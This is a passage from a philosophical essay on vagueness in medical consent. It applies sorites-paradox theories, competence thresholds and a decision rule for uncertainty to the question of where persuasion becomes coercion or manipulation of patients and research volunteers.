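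Reports of this kind are least useful for comparing pressure with deception. Until he found out about the tablet, Doctor B's patient would say that nobody had coerced him.

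## Does the lack of a sharp boundary show that there is no line?

Cohen denies that a clear boundary separates manipulation from other kinds of influence, and the Belmont commissioners could not say exactly where justifiable persuasion ends. An ancient argument called the sorites seems to justify concluding from this that there is no real line. It is usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one more grain never seems to create a heap where there wasn't one, so apparently a million grains don't make a heap either.

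### One hundred conversations

Imagine 100 versions of a conversation in which a doctor wants a patient to take a drug, identical except for how she presses him. In conversation 1, she gives her reasons once and then drops the subject. In each later conversation, she shows slightly more displeasure than in the one before. Over the series, a faint sigh becomes a frown, then a cold silence, and then a hint that it is hard to go on treating someone who ignores her advice. The hints become slightly plainer each time until, in conversation 100, she threatens to end all his care unless he takes the drug.

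On Faden and Beauchamp's theory, the patient's consent is valid only if he can refuse reasonably easily. The sorites argument about his ability to refuse runs as follows:

- In conversation 1, he can refuse reasonably easily.
- If he can refuse reasonably easily in conversation 1, he can in conversation 2.
- If he can in conversation 2, he can in conversation 3.
- The same holds for every later pair, up to conversations 99 and 100.
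- Therefore, he can refuse reasonably easily in conversation 100, when refusing will cost him all his care.

Almost everyone would reject the conclusion. But nobody has put any pressure on him in conversation 1, and each of the 99 conditional premises seems true because he would hardly notice the difference between one conversation and the next. The reasoning uses only the rule that if P is true, and if P is true then Q is true, then Q is true.

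The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three conditions for this kind of argument. The cases must be ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. Someone might object that displeasure and a threat to end care are different kinds of pressure, so the series has a natural break where the doctor first mentions the patient's care. The gradual hints are meant to prevent this. If they don't, we can build another series from threats alone, starting with a threat to make the patient wait five extra minutes at his next appointment.

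The argument also works backwards. The patient can't refuse reasonably easily in conversation 100, and removing one trace of pressure never seems to make the difference, so he can't refuse reasonably easily in conversation 1 either. Anyone who uses the sorites to show that threats leave patients free must accept an equally good argument that a doctor who gives her patient reasons once is controlling him.

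### What the argument supports

The sorites argument gives some support to the claim that the series has no sharp boundary. Without further premises, it doesn't support the conclusion that the two ends don't really differ, or that nobody can defend drawing a line anywhere in the series.

The conditional premises support the claim that there is no sharp boundary. If one trace of displeasure never makes the difference, no conversation can be the last in which the patient can refuse reasonably easily. But those premises lead to a false conclusion, so by ordinary logic we can't accept all of them. If he can refuse reasonably easily in conversation 1 but not in conversation 100, there must be a last conversation in which he can, so we seem to have to both accept and reject a sharp boundary.

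The logician George Boolos pointed out that we have a separate reason to reject the general claim behind the conditionals, that one more trace never matters. It implies that a patient who can refuse after hearing his doctor's reasons can also refuse when he is about to lose all his care, which nobody believes. Roy Sorensen suggests that people overlook this because they hear the claim as a loose generalisation, like "people have ten toes", which allows a few exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, this explanation works better for newcomers than for Boolos's logic students, who still felt the paradox after he had corrected them.

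The sorites is a paradox only because the ends of the series differ, so it doesn't show that they are alike. Small differences can add up to a large one. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington mentions a dieter who doesn't care what a single chocolate will do to her weight. The dieter is right not to care about any one chocolate, but she will still gain weight if she eats one every hour.

To conclude from the lack of a sharp boundary that persuasion and coercion are alike, we would have to assume that tiny steps can never connect things that really differ. That assumption would also imply that children and adults don't really differ. Peter Unger once held a similar view, that vague words such as "child" strictly speaking apply to nothing, although it is useful to talk as if they did. His view is no special problem for theories of influence, since it also implies that there are no doctors or patients.

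The same issue comes up in debates about free will. Some philosophers argue that if prior causes settle everything we do, we are no freer than someone whose mind has been secretly reprogrammed. In *“Free will” is vague*, Amaya argues that free will comes in degrees, with no sharp boundary between free and unfree decisions, and that this helps to explain why such arguments fail.

The claim that nobody can defend a line depends on the assumption that a line is defensible only if the cases on either side of it differ in some important way. That is doubtful, since few people object to a legal age of majority on the ground that nobody changes much overnight. Some lines are also plainly worse than others. A line after conversation 3 or conversation 97 would misclassify clear cases, while one somewhere in the middle would not.

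### What someone has to decide about conversation 50

Suppose a hospital ethicist has to decide whether the patient's consent in conversation 50 was valid. She might lack information. The *Vagueness* entry describes a boy whose mother can't tell by looking whether he is obese, so she calculates his body mass index and consults a chart. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible inquiry could settle the question. The ethicist should likewise find out more about this patient, for example whether he could easily have found another doctor.

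The ethicist might also give up looking for a line too early. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, even though "Where does a snake's tail begin?" sounds like a question without an answer. If she knows everything relevant about the patient and is still unsure, what she should think depends on which theory of vagueness is right.

### A line that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism, the view that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On this view, there is a last conversation in which the patient can refuse reasonably easily, but we can't discover which it is. Suppose it is conversation 47. Then the conditional linking 47 to 48 is false, and the argument fails. Williamson thinks that speakers' use of a phrase fixes its boundary, but that nobody could know all the relevant facts about that use or how they determine the boundary.

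He also explains why we can't find the line. Our knowledge of such matters is inexact, so it needs a margin for error. The ethicist can know that the patient can refuse reasonably easily in one conversation only if he can also do so in the next, since otherwise she would be right only by luck. The patient can refuse reasonably easily in conversation 47 but not in 48, so she can't know that he can in 47.

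An epistemicist can also explain why each conditional seems true. If we spread our confidence evenly over the 99 steps, each has about a 1 per cent chance of containing the line. We tend to round that down to zero, even though the 99 chances add up to certainty.

Many people still find it incredible that one sigh could make the difference. Hartry Field thinks that a rational man can't even fear that he has just crossed the threshold into old age. It is similarly hard to imagine a doctor worrying that her last sigh invalidated her patient's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, on this theory, we can't know where the boundary is or, apparently, how our use of the word determines it. These objections give us reason to doubt the theory, but they don't refute it.

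If Williamson is right, the ethicist's question about conversation 50 has a correct answer that she can't know. The doctor may have wronged her patient without anyone ever being able to tell. The ethicist should therefore treat the case like any other uncertain one and consider which mistake would be worse.

### True wherever we draw the line

Kit Fine and other supervaluationists deny that there is a hidden line. They think our use of a vague phrase leaves open several acceptable ways of making it precise. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

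Suppose the acceptable ways of making "reasonably easily" precise put the patient's last easy refusal anywhere from conversation 31 to conversation 70. Then he can refuse reasonably easily in conversation 31 and can't in conversation 71, and it is neither true nor false that he can in conversation 50. The conditional linking 50 to 51 is false if we draw the line exactly between them and true if we draw it anywhere else, so it is neither true nor false. The same applies to every other conditional between 31 and 71. But wherever we draw the line, one of these conditionals is false. So it is false that all the conditionals hold, although no particular conditional is false.

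By the same reasoning, it is true that there is a last conversation in which the patient can refuse reasonably easily, but it isn't true of any particular conversation that it is the last one. Critics find this evasive, since supervaluationists say there is a cut-off but then deny that it is sharp. Fine's defenders reply that a cut-off is sharp only if there is a particular place where it falls.

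On this theory, the ethicist has no fact to discover about conversation 50, but her verdicts must still be consistent with each other. On every acceptable way of drawing the line, a patient who can refuse reasonably easily in conversation 50 can also do so in conversation 49. So she would certainly be wrong to accept his consent in 50 and reject it in 49.

It doesn't follow that the ethicist may believe whatever she likes about 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that anyone who admits a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" is not free to believe that it is seaworthy. William James was more permissive and thought people may believe beyond the evidence when they face a forced and momentous choice. Her choice is forced, because the patient will either get the drug based on this consent or not. But she can decide how to treat his consent without believing anything about how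 easily he could have refused.

### Degrees of truth

Some philosophers think that truth itself comes in degrees, from 0 for complete falsehood to 1 for complete truth. Under a rule due to the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional is completely true if its second part is at least as true as its first. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between them:

degree of "if P, then Q" = 1 − (degree of P − degree of Q)

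Suppose it is completely true that the patient can refuse reasonably easily in conversation 1, and that each conditional is true to degree 0.99. The rule then implies that the claim's degree of truth falls by 0.01 at each step, to 0.99 for conversation 2 and 0.98 for conversation 3. It reaches 0.51 for conversation 50 and 0.01 for conversation 100. A hundredth conditional, leading to a slightly worse threat, would bring the degree down to 0.

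Degrees of truth explain the appeal of the argument, because every premise is almost completely true. Even the claim that all the conditionals hold is true to degree 0.99, if a general claim is as true as its least true instance. Defenders of degrees disagree about where the argument goes wrong. If a valid argument only has to lead from completely true premises to a completely true conclusion, this one is valid, but its premises aren't all completely true. Under Kenton Machina's stricter standard, the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise, so the argument is invalid.

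Even steps are convenient but not very realistic, since people are hardly less sure about conversation 4 than about conversation 3. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* illustrates a more gradual pattern with the word "tall". It draws a height threshold at random from a bell curve centred on 180 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5. A man of 180 centimetres has an even chance of exceeding the threshold, and a man of 185 has a chance of about 84 per cent. These figures are probabilities, not degrees of truth, but they show how a claim's degree of truth can change slowly near the ends of a series and faster in the middle.

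Critics ask what makes 0.51 more accurate than 0.48 for conversation 50. They also object to some consequences of the usual rules. For example, if "he can refuse reasonably easily" is true to degree 0.51, its denial is true to degree 0.49. The contradiction that he both can and can't is then also true to degree 0.49, because a claim joined by "and" is only as true as its less true part.

This theory gives the ethicist a degree of truth but doesn't settle whether she should accept the patient's consent. Suppose she decides to accept consent whenever the claim is true to a degree above 0.5. She will then accept the patient's consent in conversation 50 and reject it in conversation 51, where the degree is exactly 0.5. The theory avoids a sudden change from truth to falsehood, but she still needs a cutoff for accepting consent, and the theory doesn't determine where it should be.

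### A line that moves

Contextualists think that the boundaries of vague words shift as people use them. In Diana Raffman's version, a speaker who goes through the series in order eventually switches her answer, and then also changes her mind about the cases just before. Suppose the ethicist says that the patient can refuse reasonably easily in every conversation up to 56, but not in 57. If a colleague asks her again about 56, she will now say that he can't there either. She never puts two neighbouring conversations on opposite sides of the line while comparing them, so every conditional seems true to her.

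Graff's *Shifting Sands* (2000) defends a related view on which the boundary is sharp but depends on the speaker's interests. It moves as the speaker considers each pair of cases, so it never falls between the two being considered. Hans Kamp had earlier proposed that each conditional is true in its own context, which includes what speakers have already accepted, although the general claim is false.

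One objection is that Raffman explains how people behave when they go through a series of conversations, but the sorites paradox concerns the conversations themselves, whether or not anyone classifies them. A defender can answer that what counts as a slight difference already depends on what people notice.

On this theory, the ethicist's verdict on conversation 50 may depend on which cases she has just been considering, and perhaps on what she wants the verdict for. After a morning of reading about threats, she might think that a cold silence puts no real pressure on a patient. Two ethicists could also disagree about 50 and both be right, because each has a different boundary in mind. This would be little help to a patient who wants to know whether his doctor had his permission.

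### The edges of a grey zone

The ethicist might mark a grey zone instead of a single line, saying that the patient can clearly refuse reasonably easily in conversations 1 to 30, that he clearly can't in conversations 71 to 100, and that the rest are borderline. But this replaces one doubtful boundary with two, because the sorites works on "clearly" too. If he can clearly refuse reasonably easily in conversation 30, it seems that one more trace of displeasure can't make it unclear in conversation 31. By the same steps, he clearly can in conversation 50, which she called borderline.

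Twilight lies between day and night, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Adding categories doesn't help, because each new one has unclear edges too. Mark Sainsbury said of theories with infinitely many degrees of truth that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". He compares falling under a vague word to feeling the pull of a magnetic pole rather than sitting in a pigeonhole. Defenders of degrees can reply that a polygon with more sides is a better model of a circle, even though it never becomes one.

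The other theories have the same problem. The supervaluationist example assumed that the acceptable cut-offs run exactly from conversation 31 to conversation 70, but "acceptable" is also vague. Williamson can admit that the grey zone has edges and say that we don't know where they are, just as we don't know where the original line is.

Some philosophers think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Raffman notes that people don't talk about borderline borderline cases. She also cites evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that calling a case borderline is always optional. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, argues that those who find higher-order vagueness incoherent confuse it with another kind of borderline borderline case. Whoever is right, the ethicist can't use a grey zone to avoid drawing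 lines, because if she sends doubtful cases to a committee, she still has to decide whether conversation 31 is doubtful enough to send.

### When it is unclear which features count

So far, only the doctor's pressure has varied, and everyone knows that more pressure makes refusing harder. "Manipulation" can also be unclear in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of cutting off one of a two-headed man's heads. We know how many heads he had and how many he has left, but we can't say whether he was decapitated, because it is unclear whether "decapitate" means removing a head or leaving someone without one.

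Ackerman thinks that "manipulation" is often unclear in a similar way, which she calls "combinatorial vagueness". We may know everything about an influence and still not know which of its features count toward its being manipulation, or how much. Suppose a doctor tells her patient that she is going to play on his fear of dying so that he won't put off treatment, and then does it. She works on his emotions, but she hides nothing and wants nothing for herself. Even if we measured his fear more precisely, we wouldn't know whether she manipulated him, because we are unsure how much her openness matters.

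Cohen gives an example in which the words stay the same and only the context changes. "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" can be a reminder of what a choice will cost, a way of exerting pressure, or an outright threat. Likewise, the doctor's last sentence in conversation 100 might be an honest warning if she ran a clinic that couldn't treat people safely without the drug. The series works only because everything else in it is held fixed.

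It is hard to build a sorites argument from features that are simply present or absent. An influence that involves deception, pressure, selfishness and exploiting a weakness is clearly manipulative, and one with none of these features is presumably not. But only four steps separate the two, and each is large. It would not be strange if removing the deception, for example, made the influence no longer manipulative.

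If the features of manipulation come in degrees, we can build a sorites series for it as easily as for baldness. A salesman might begin by lying heavily, pressing hard and exploiting a customer's loneliness. In each later case he lies a little less, until he is completely honest, and then he presses a little less, until he is just stating the price. But there are many routes between the same two ends, and if he eases the pressure first, the doubtful cases may come at a different stage.

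Solving the sorites paradox would not remove combinatorial vagueness. The ethicist could set exact limits for pressure and deception and still not know whether selfishness counts. Fine's theory handles this best, because acceptable ways of making "manipulation" precise can differ over which features matter as well as how much of each is enough. Degrees of truth fit less well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we may be unable to say which of two patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness, but a single numerical scale forces an answer.

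Williamson could say that usage settles which features count in a way we can't trace. But his margin for error explains only why we can't tell very similar cases apart, and the doubt in the decapitation riddle has nothing to do with small differences.

### Whether the difference matters

A sceptic can grant all this and still object that clear cases at the ends show only that a phrase marks a difference, not that the difference matters morally. "Tall" also has clear cases at both ends, and hardly anything of moral importance depends on being tall. Perhaps each trace of displeasure makes the doctor's conduct a little worse, and the point at which the patient can no longer refuse reasonably easily has no special moral importance.

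Some philosophers' views indirectly support this objection. Sophie Gibert, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that we don't need to define manipulation to answer important moral questions about it. Anne Barnhill thinks that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. The sceptic could go further and say that once we know how frightened the patient was and what he stood to lose, asking which side of a line he was on adds nothing.

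This objection can't be right about everything in the series. Most people would say that the patient's yes gives the doctor permission to go ahead in conversation 1 but not in conversation 100. That is a moral difference, and it doesn't depend on what we call the doctor's behaviour.

The sceptic can accept this difference and still deny that there is a threshold. Perhaps consent weakens gradually, and the weaker it is, the stronger the doctor's other reasons for going ahead must be. The doctor would still have to decide whether to go ahead, but no particular amount of pressure would settle that decision regardless of what was at stake. The lack of a sharp boundary doesn't favour this view, because a threshold can matter even if nobody can say exactly where it is.

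Defenders of a threshold therefore need to explain why a patient's consent stops being valid when refusing is no longer reasonably easy, rather than when he becomes frightened or when the doctor does something she has no right to do. Wertheimer's example of the surgeon makes this harder to explain, because her patient can hardly refuse to pay and yet seems to consent validly.

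## How can a limit be justified on a scale without a natural break?

Beauchamp and Childress admit in *Respect for Autonomy* that the line between substantial and insubstantial autonomy "may appear arbitrary", but they argue that people can set it carefully by considering what the decision is for. How much understanding and freedom from control is enough may differ between choosing a diet, a university and an operation.

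Consent is supposed to let patients decide what happens to their bodies, and this purpose rules out limits near either end of the scale. A hospital would defeat it by accepting the patient's consent in the last of the 100 conversations, when his doctor threatens to end all his care. A hospital would also defeat it by rejecting consent whenever a doctor sighed, because hardly anyone could then agree to treatment. But the purpose doesn't determine which of several neighbouring points in the middle should be the limit. If patients still decide for themselves under a rule that accepts consent up to conversation 48, they also do so under a rule that stops at 47 or 52.

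Beauchamp and Childress mention "meaningful decision making" as the purpose, but that is also a matter of degree. Someone who can't say how much pressure is too much probably can't say how much pressure makes a decision meaningless either.

The purpose of a limit therefore justifies a range of possible limits rather than one exact point, which is often enough. Nobody expects a council that sets a 20 mph limit outside a school to show that 21 would be dangerous. More is at stake in a hospital, where a patient on the wrong side of the line may go without a treatment he wants or get one he never freely accepted.

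### Competence as a precedent

Hospitals already use a threshold like this to decide whose medical decisions they will accept. Beauchamp and Childress define competence as the ability to perform a task, so a person may be competent to raise dachshunds but not to stand trial. These abilities come in degrees. In an emergency room, an experienced patient is likely to be better at deciding about a procedure than a frightened newcomer. But if both are above the threshold, doctors treat them as equally competent and give their refusals equal weight.

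Setting the threshold for competence involves choosing which abilities matter, how much of them a patient needs, and which test to use. Beauchamp and Childress regard all of these as value judgments. Whether a particular patient passes becomes a question of fact only after someone has made those choices. They list seven competing standards of incompetence. The least demanding disqualifies only people who can't express a preference, and the most demanding disqualifies anyone who can't reach a reasonable decision.

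The purpose of consent counts against the most demanding standard, which would let an assessor reject a patient's choice for being unreasonable. It helps less in deciding whether a patient must give a reason for her choice or only understand it. Tests don't settle this either, since reviews of the available instruments, including one that covered 23, found that they give variable results.

One of Beauchamp and Childress's cases is close to the border between incompetence and outside control. A woman who had previously managed her back pain with a brace strongly believed she should do so again. Her physician, an eminent surgeon and the only one in her city suited to treat her, kept pressing for an operation. She was ill, frightened and deferential, and when the surgeon asked her to sign the consent form, she was psychologically unable to refuse. Beauchamp and Childress conclude that she was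 competent in general but not on this occasion. They could equally have said that the surgeon controlled her. Her consent is doubtful either way, but a hospital would respond to incompetence by assessing patients more carefully and to control by telling surgeons to stop insisting.

### Should the line move with the stakes?

Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1986) is about making decisions for elderly people who can't decide for themselves. They argue that "no single standard of decision-making competence is adequate" (quoted in Beauchamp and Childress), because the level of competence required should depend on the consequences of the decision. On this sliding scale, a child might be competent to decide about a tranquilliser but not about surgery.

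Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, describes an awkward result of the scale. Joe needs a safe operation that may save his life. Because refusing is much riskier than agreeing, he might be competent to consent but not to refuse, even though he needs to understand the same facts for either decision.

Beauchamp and Childress think supporters of the sliding scale confuse risk with difficulty. A decision about spinal fusion takes more ability than one about a mild tranquilliser because it is more complicated, not because it is more dangerous. They would keep the required level of competence fixed and ask for stronger evidence of it when the risk is greater. Some statutes similarly require a higher standard of evidence for competence to make an advance directive, a record of wishes about future treatment, than for competence to revoke one.

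Wilks, whom Pugh quotes, defends the sliding scale with a good analogy of a mediocre acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope with a net but not without one. Pugh replies that not getting hurt is part of being good at walking a tightrope. But being able to decide for yourself doesn't include choosing safely, since people can make their own decisions and still come to harm.

Wilks also objects that checking less carefully amounts to lowering the standard, just as setting an easier exam does. Pugh answers that a student who passes an easy exam without knowing the material still doesn't know it. This seems right. Likewise, if a hospital wrongly accepts a patient's consent after a casual check, the check doesn't make the choice his own.

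According to Pugh, Douglas would make the test for competence stricter when a patient refuses treatment, because wrongly accepting a refusal may leave the patient without care he needs. Pugh objects that a stricter test also overrides more competent patients, and that this mistake can be just as grave when the stakes are high. He would instead seek better evidence, which can reduce both kinds of mistake. In one of his examples, Elliot, who has recently moved into a care home, breaks his leg and tells hospital staff he doesn't want to go back to the home. The nurses suspect he is depressed and confused. A specialist in old-age psychiatry might show they are wrong, and his daughter might say whether his wish fits what he has said before.

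Kim and Berens (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, defend a threshold that moves with risk. They compare it with a fixed threshold at the midpoint of a scale of abilities. The fixed threshold disqualifies more competent people from low-risk decisions and accepts more incompetent people for high-risk ones. Since low-risk decisions are much more common, they conclude that the fixed threshold disqualifies more competent people overall. Critics often call risk-sensitive thresholds paternalistic, so this is a surprising point in their favour. But the result depends on the position of the fixed threshold, and a lower one would disqualify fewer people.

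Bioethicists remain divided over whether the threshold for decision-making capacity should vary with risk. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found 41 publications that took a side, of which 22 supported a varying threshold, mostly because of its intuitive appeal and practical merits. Some psychiatrists work this way. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study, describes a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing whom one assessor judged unable to decide what to eat. After a therapist explained that the risk of choking was lower than the staff had thought, a psychiatrist judged that she could decide. The two assessors may simply have disagreed, but her abilities had apparently stayed the same while the estimated risk fell.

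The same question arises about pressure. On Buchanan and Brock's view, a doctor's sigh might invalidate a patient's consent to a dangerous operation but not to an aspirin. On Beauchamp and Childress's view, the danger doesn't change how controlling the sigh was, but the hospital should check this more carefully before the operation. Beauchamp and Childress's approach seems better for pressure, because danger gives a patient more reason to refuse and so may even make the sigh easier to resist. But sometimes the hospital can't find out more and has to decide while still unsure.

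### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

Suppose a hospital committee has to accept or reject a patient's consent without knowing whether his doctor controlled him. Let p be the probability that she did. Let B be the cost of blocking a legitimate influence, which here means rejecting a valid consent, and let H be the harm of allowing a controlling one. If the committee blocks the influence, its expected cost is (1 − p) × B, because blocking is a mistake only if the influence was legitimate. If it allows the influence, the expected cost is p × H. Blocking is therefore better when

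p × H > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently p > B / (B + H).

If accepting an invalid consent (H) is nine times as bad as rejecting a valid one (B), the committee should reject consent when there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the doctor controlled the patient. The cut-off rises to 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and to 75 per cent if rejecting a valid consent is three times as bad as accepting an invalid one.

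Suppose the committee thinks that the patient stops being able to refuse reasonably easily at one of the 99 steps in the series of 100 conversations, and that each step is equally likely. The probability that this has happened by conversation n is then (n − 1)/99. If B is 1 and H is 9, the committee should reject consent from conversation 11 onwards. If B and H are equal, it should reject consent only from conversation 51 onwards, even though its evidence is the same.

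The committee can therefore justify a line without a natural break. It doesn't have to believe that conversation 11 differs in any important way from conversation 10. With B at 1 and H at 9, the expected loss in conversation 11 is about 0.91 if the committee accepts the consent and 0.90 if it rejects it, so drawing the line one conversation too late would make almost no difference. In conversation 50, the expected loss is about 4.45 for accepting and 0.51 for rejecting. It is therefore important to put the line in roughly the right place, but its exact position matters little.

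The rule also shows that people may disagree about the size of a risk or about when to act on it. *Risk assessment and decision making about in-labour transfer from rural maternity care* uses a model that separates a clinician's judgment of the risk from the threshold at which she acts on it. Two clinicians could agree about the danger to a woman in labour and still disagree about whether to transfer her. Similarly, two members of an ethics committee may agree that there is a 20 per cent chance a doctor controlled her patient, but only one of them may want to reject the patient's consent.

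### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the influence either was controlling or wasn't, and that the committee doesn't know which. This fits Williamson's view that vague words have hidden boundaries. On Fine's theory, there may be no fact about whether conversation 50 was controlling, so it is unclear what p would measure. The formula still works on his theory for ordinary uncertainty, such as whether the patient could have found another doctor.

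It also treats all controlling influences as equally harmful and all mistaken rejections as equally bad. But a threat that barely controls someone may wrong him less than one that terrifies him.

The formula also leaves B and H unspecified. Most of the moral disagreement is about their ratio, and writing them as numbers doesn't settle it. Pugh's principles make this harder, because he holds that respecting a patient's autonomous choice has priority over promoting the patient's interests. If so, a committee can't justify overriding an autonomous choice just by showing that enough good will come of it, so H can't include every way the patient might end up worse off.

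A rule can also change the behavior it limits. If a hospital announces that doctors may show disappointment once but not twice, some doctors who had never shown it may start doing so once. The committee then faces a different range of cases from the one it considered when it set the limit.

Finally, the formula offers only two options, but a committee can often find out more or have someone else ask the patient again. These steps have drawbacks too. *Capacity Reconceptualized* (2024) proposes treating a challenge to a patient's competence as a medical intervention with side effects, and avoiding it when it is unlikely to change the treatment. Pugh adds that close scrutiny can distress patients and make them trust themselves less.

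### How much manipulation is acceptable in recruiting?

Recruiting people for medical research is a good test for these ideas, because researchers need volunteers and often know how to get them. Mandava and Millum discuss an invented researcher, Dr. Khan, who is short of participants for a trial of a blood-pressure drug. A colleague advises him to make patients wait, wear his white coat and stethoscope, and sit behind his desk when he asks them to enroll, because patients don't like to say no to doctors.

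Mandava and Millum use "manipulation" only for influences that disrespect autonomy without being coercive. They therefore regard all manipulation as *pro tanto* wrong, but don't think it always invalidates consent. They object that Faden and Beauchamp give no criteria for telling which manipulation is substantially controlling. Faden and Beauchamp's phrase "reasonably easily" does leave this open.

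Mandava and Millum look for a cut-off by asking why coercion invalidates consent. A threat to splash someone's shoes with water is too weak to invalidate it. They suggest that a threat becomes controlling when we would no longer hold the threatened person responsible for what she does, which is roughly when she has no reasonable alternative. For example, a cashier who empties the till for an armed robber has done nothing wrong.

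They then apply this test to three kinds of manipulation. Deceptive manipulation hides facts that matter to the decision, as when a man sells a broken bicycle by saying it is in perfect shape. It invalidates consent because the buyer doesn't understand what she is agreeing to. Motivational manipulation gets people to act on desires they would reject on reflection, as when a member of the Hare Krishna movement hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation, and she gives because she feels bad about walking on. In circumstantial manipulation, someone wrongfully changes a person's situation until the desired act is the most reasonable one. For example, a man pretends to forget his wallet at an expensive restaurant, so his friend ends up paying. Both the passer-by and the friend know what they are agreeing to and could reasonably refuse, so their consent is valid.

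Manipulation that leaves consent valid can still be wrong. Mandava and Millum would permit it only if the outcome is good enough and nobody can achieve it by less objectionable means. In parts of northern Ghana, researchers apparently can't work without first getting the local chief's approval, which may pressure people to take part. Mandava and Millum think that an important enough study could justify this pressure. Dr. Khan's trial doesn't qualify, because it is hard to believe that it is so important or needs such methods. If it offered patients substantial benefits, telling them so would probably be enough to get them to enroll.

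Mandava and Millum set the limit for pressure higher than Faden and Beauchamp do. A patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor has a reasonable alternative, so Mandava and Millum would presumably accept his consent and blame the doctor. Faden and Beauchamp would accept it only if he could refuse reasonably easily. An advantage of the higher limit is that a doctor's clumsy remark doesn't invalidate a patient's decision.

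But the higher limit leaves out people like the woman with the back brace, who had a reasonable alternative and couldn't bring herself to choose it. Mandava and Millum consider a similar case, in which peer pressure upsets a group of mothers so much that they can't weigh the pros and cons of a trial. They say the mothers' consent would be invalid because the mothers had lost the capacity to decide, not because anyone controlled them. So the limit on pressure stays simple only because the difficult cases are decided by the threshold of competence.

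### "Undue influence" in American research

US federal research regulations use the Belmont Report's terms "coercion" and "undue influence" but define neither, as Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009) point out in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*. The regulations do name groups likely to be vulnerable to either, including children, prisoners and economically disadvantaged people, and require additional safeguards for studies that recruit from these groups.

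Most commentators think that an offer becomes undue influence when it leads someone to ignore or undervalue the risks of a study. Appelbaum and colleagues found no consensus about when that happens, and they doubt that a single threshold would be right for everyone, because it would depend on a person's finances, insurance and access to other treatment. One man they interviewed had been using cocaine for about ten years and had no settled home or job. He joined a treatment study partly for the $1,100 but also because several weeks in hospital would get him away from his situation and clear his head. Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether the money influenced him unduly.

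The evidence about payments was thin at the time. In one experiment, researchers paid substance abusers between $10 and $160 to attend follow-up appointments. Larger payments improved attendance, and the researchers found no sign of undue influence. When a hypothetical study paid more, pharmacy students didn't think it less risky, but they were less willing to tell investigators about activities that might exclude them. If money makes people conceal such activities, it can endanger them without distorting their view of the risk.

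Appelbaum and colleagues propose that a decision is involuntary only if an external, intentional and illegitimate influence caused it. A wife may tell her husband that she will leave him unless he joins a study to get treatment for his drinking, but his doctor may not threaten to stop caring for him unless he joins, because the doctor has taken on a duty to him. Under these criteria, the limit depends largely on what people are entitled to do to one another, so a great deal of pressure from a spouse can count as legitimate.

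They also advise keeping the law's presumption that a choice is voluntary unless an influence clearly meets all four criteria, which sets a high cut-off for p in the formula. The boards that review studies in advance are more cautious, since they can require safeguards before anyone is pressured. The difference makes sense because treatment aims to help the patient, whereas research aims mainly to produce knowledge, so wrongly keeping someone out of a study will often harm them less than wrongly denying them treatment.

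### Three ways to write a rule

A hospital could adopt a bright-line rule, such as a maximum payment for volunteers or a ban on doctors recruiting their own patients. Everyone knows in advance what such a rule requires, but it gives the wrong result in some cases. The ban, for example, may exclude a patient who heard about a study from her doctor and wants to join. A doctor who obeys the rule can also still press a patient in ways it doesn't mention.

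An open standard, such as "no undue influence", lets a board consider each study and its participants, so it could treat a nervous patient differently from a retired judge. But Appelbaum and colleagues report that institutions have developed payment rules of thumb that have little evidence behind them and apparently vary a good deal. One board might reject a payment that another accepts, and volunteers have no way to know which board is right.

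The hospital could also draw two lines, accepting clear cases on one side, rejecting clear cases on the other, and reviewing those in between. Kim and Berens show a zone of uncertainty like this between the obviously competent and the obviously incompetent. In the contested zone, another doctor could ask the patient again, or a consent monitor could sit in on the conversation. (Appelbaum and colleagues knew of no study of whether such monitors help.)

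The edges of the contested zone are as open to question as a single line, but they are easier to justify. Suppose again that B is 1 and H is 9, and that a review always finds the right answer but adds a loss of 0.2. The committee should order a review whenever accepting and rejecting both have an expected loss above 0.2, which means reviewing conversations 4 to 80 in the series. If a review adds a loss of 0.6, the zone narrows to conversations 8 to 40, and at 0.9 or more it shrinks to a single line. Real reviewers make mistakes, which would narrow the zone further.

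A patient just inside the zone between the two lines gets an extra conversation rather than a final rejection, so a small error in placing the edge does him less harm. This is a strong reason to use two lines for serious decisions that are not too numerous, such as consent to surgery or to a risky trial. A single bright line may be better where reviewers would have too many cases or where people need to know immediately what they may do. Lawmakers who want to limit influence by AI systems face the same choice.

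### Weighing degrees of wrongness

All these designs assume that there should be a threshold. The sceptic who thinks that consent weakens gradually would drop the threshold and let the doctor weigh the strength of the patient's consent against the benefits of treatment.

Culver and Gert (1990) say in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* that a patient's incompetence is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify overruling his refusal. If they are right, knowing which side of the competence threshold he is on doesn't settle what his doctor should do.

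Weighing works well for judging what the doctor did. A frown is less bad than a threat, and a hospital can respond in proportion, with a quiet word for the frown and dismissal for the threat, without drawing a sharp line between innocent and wrongful pressure.

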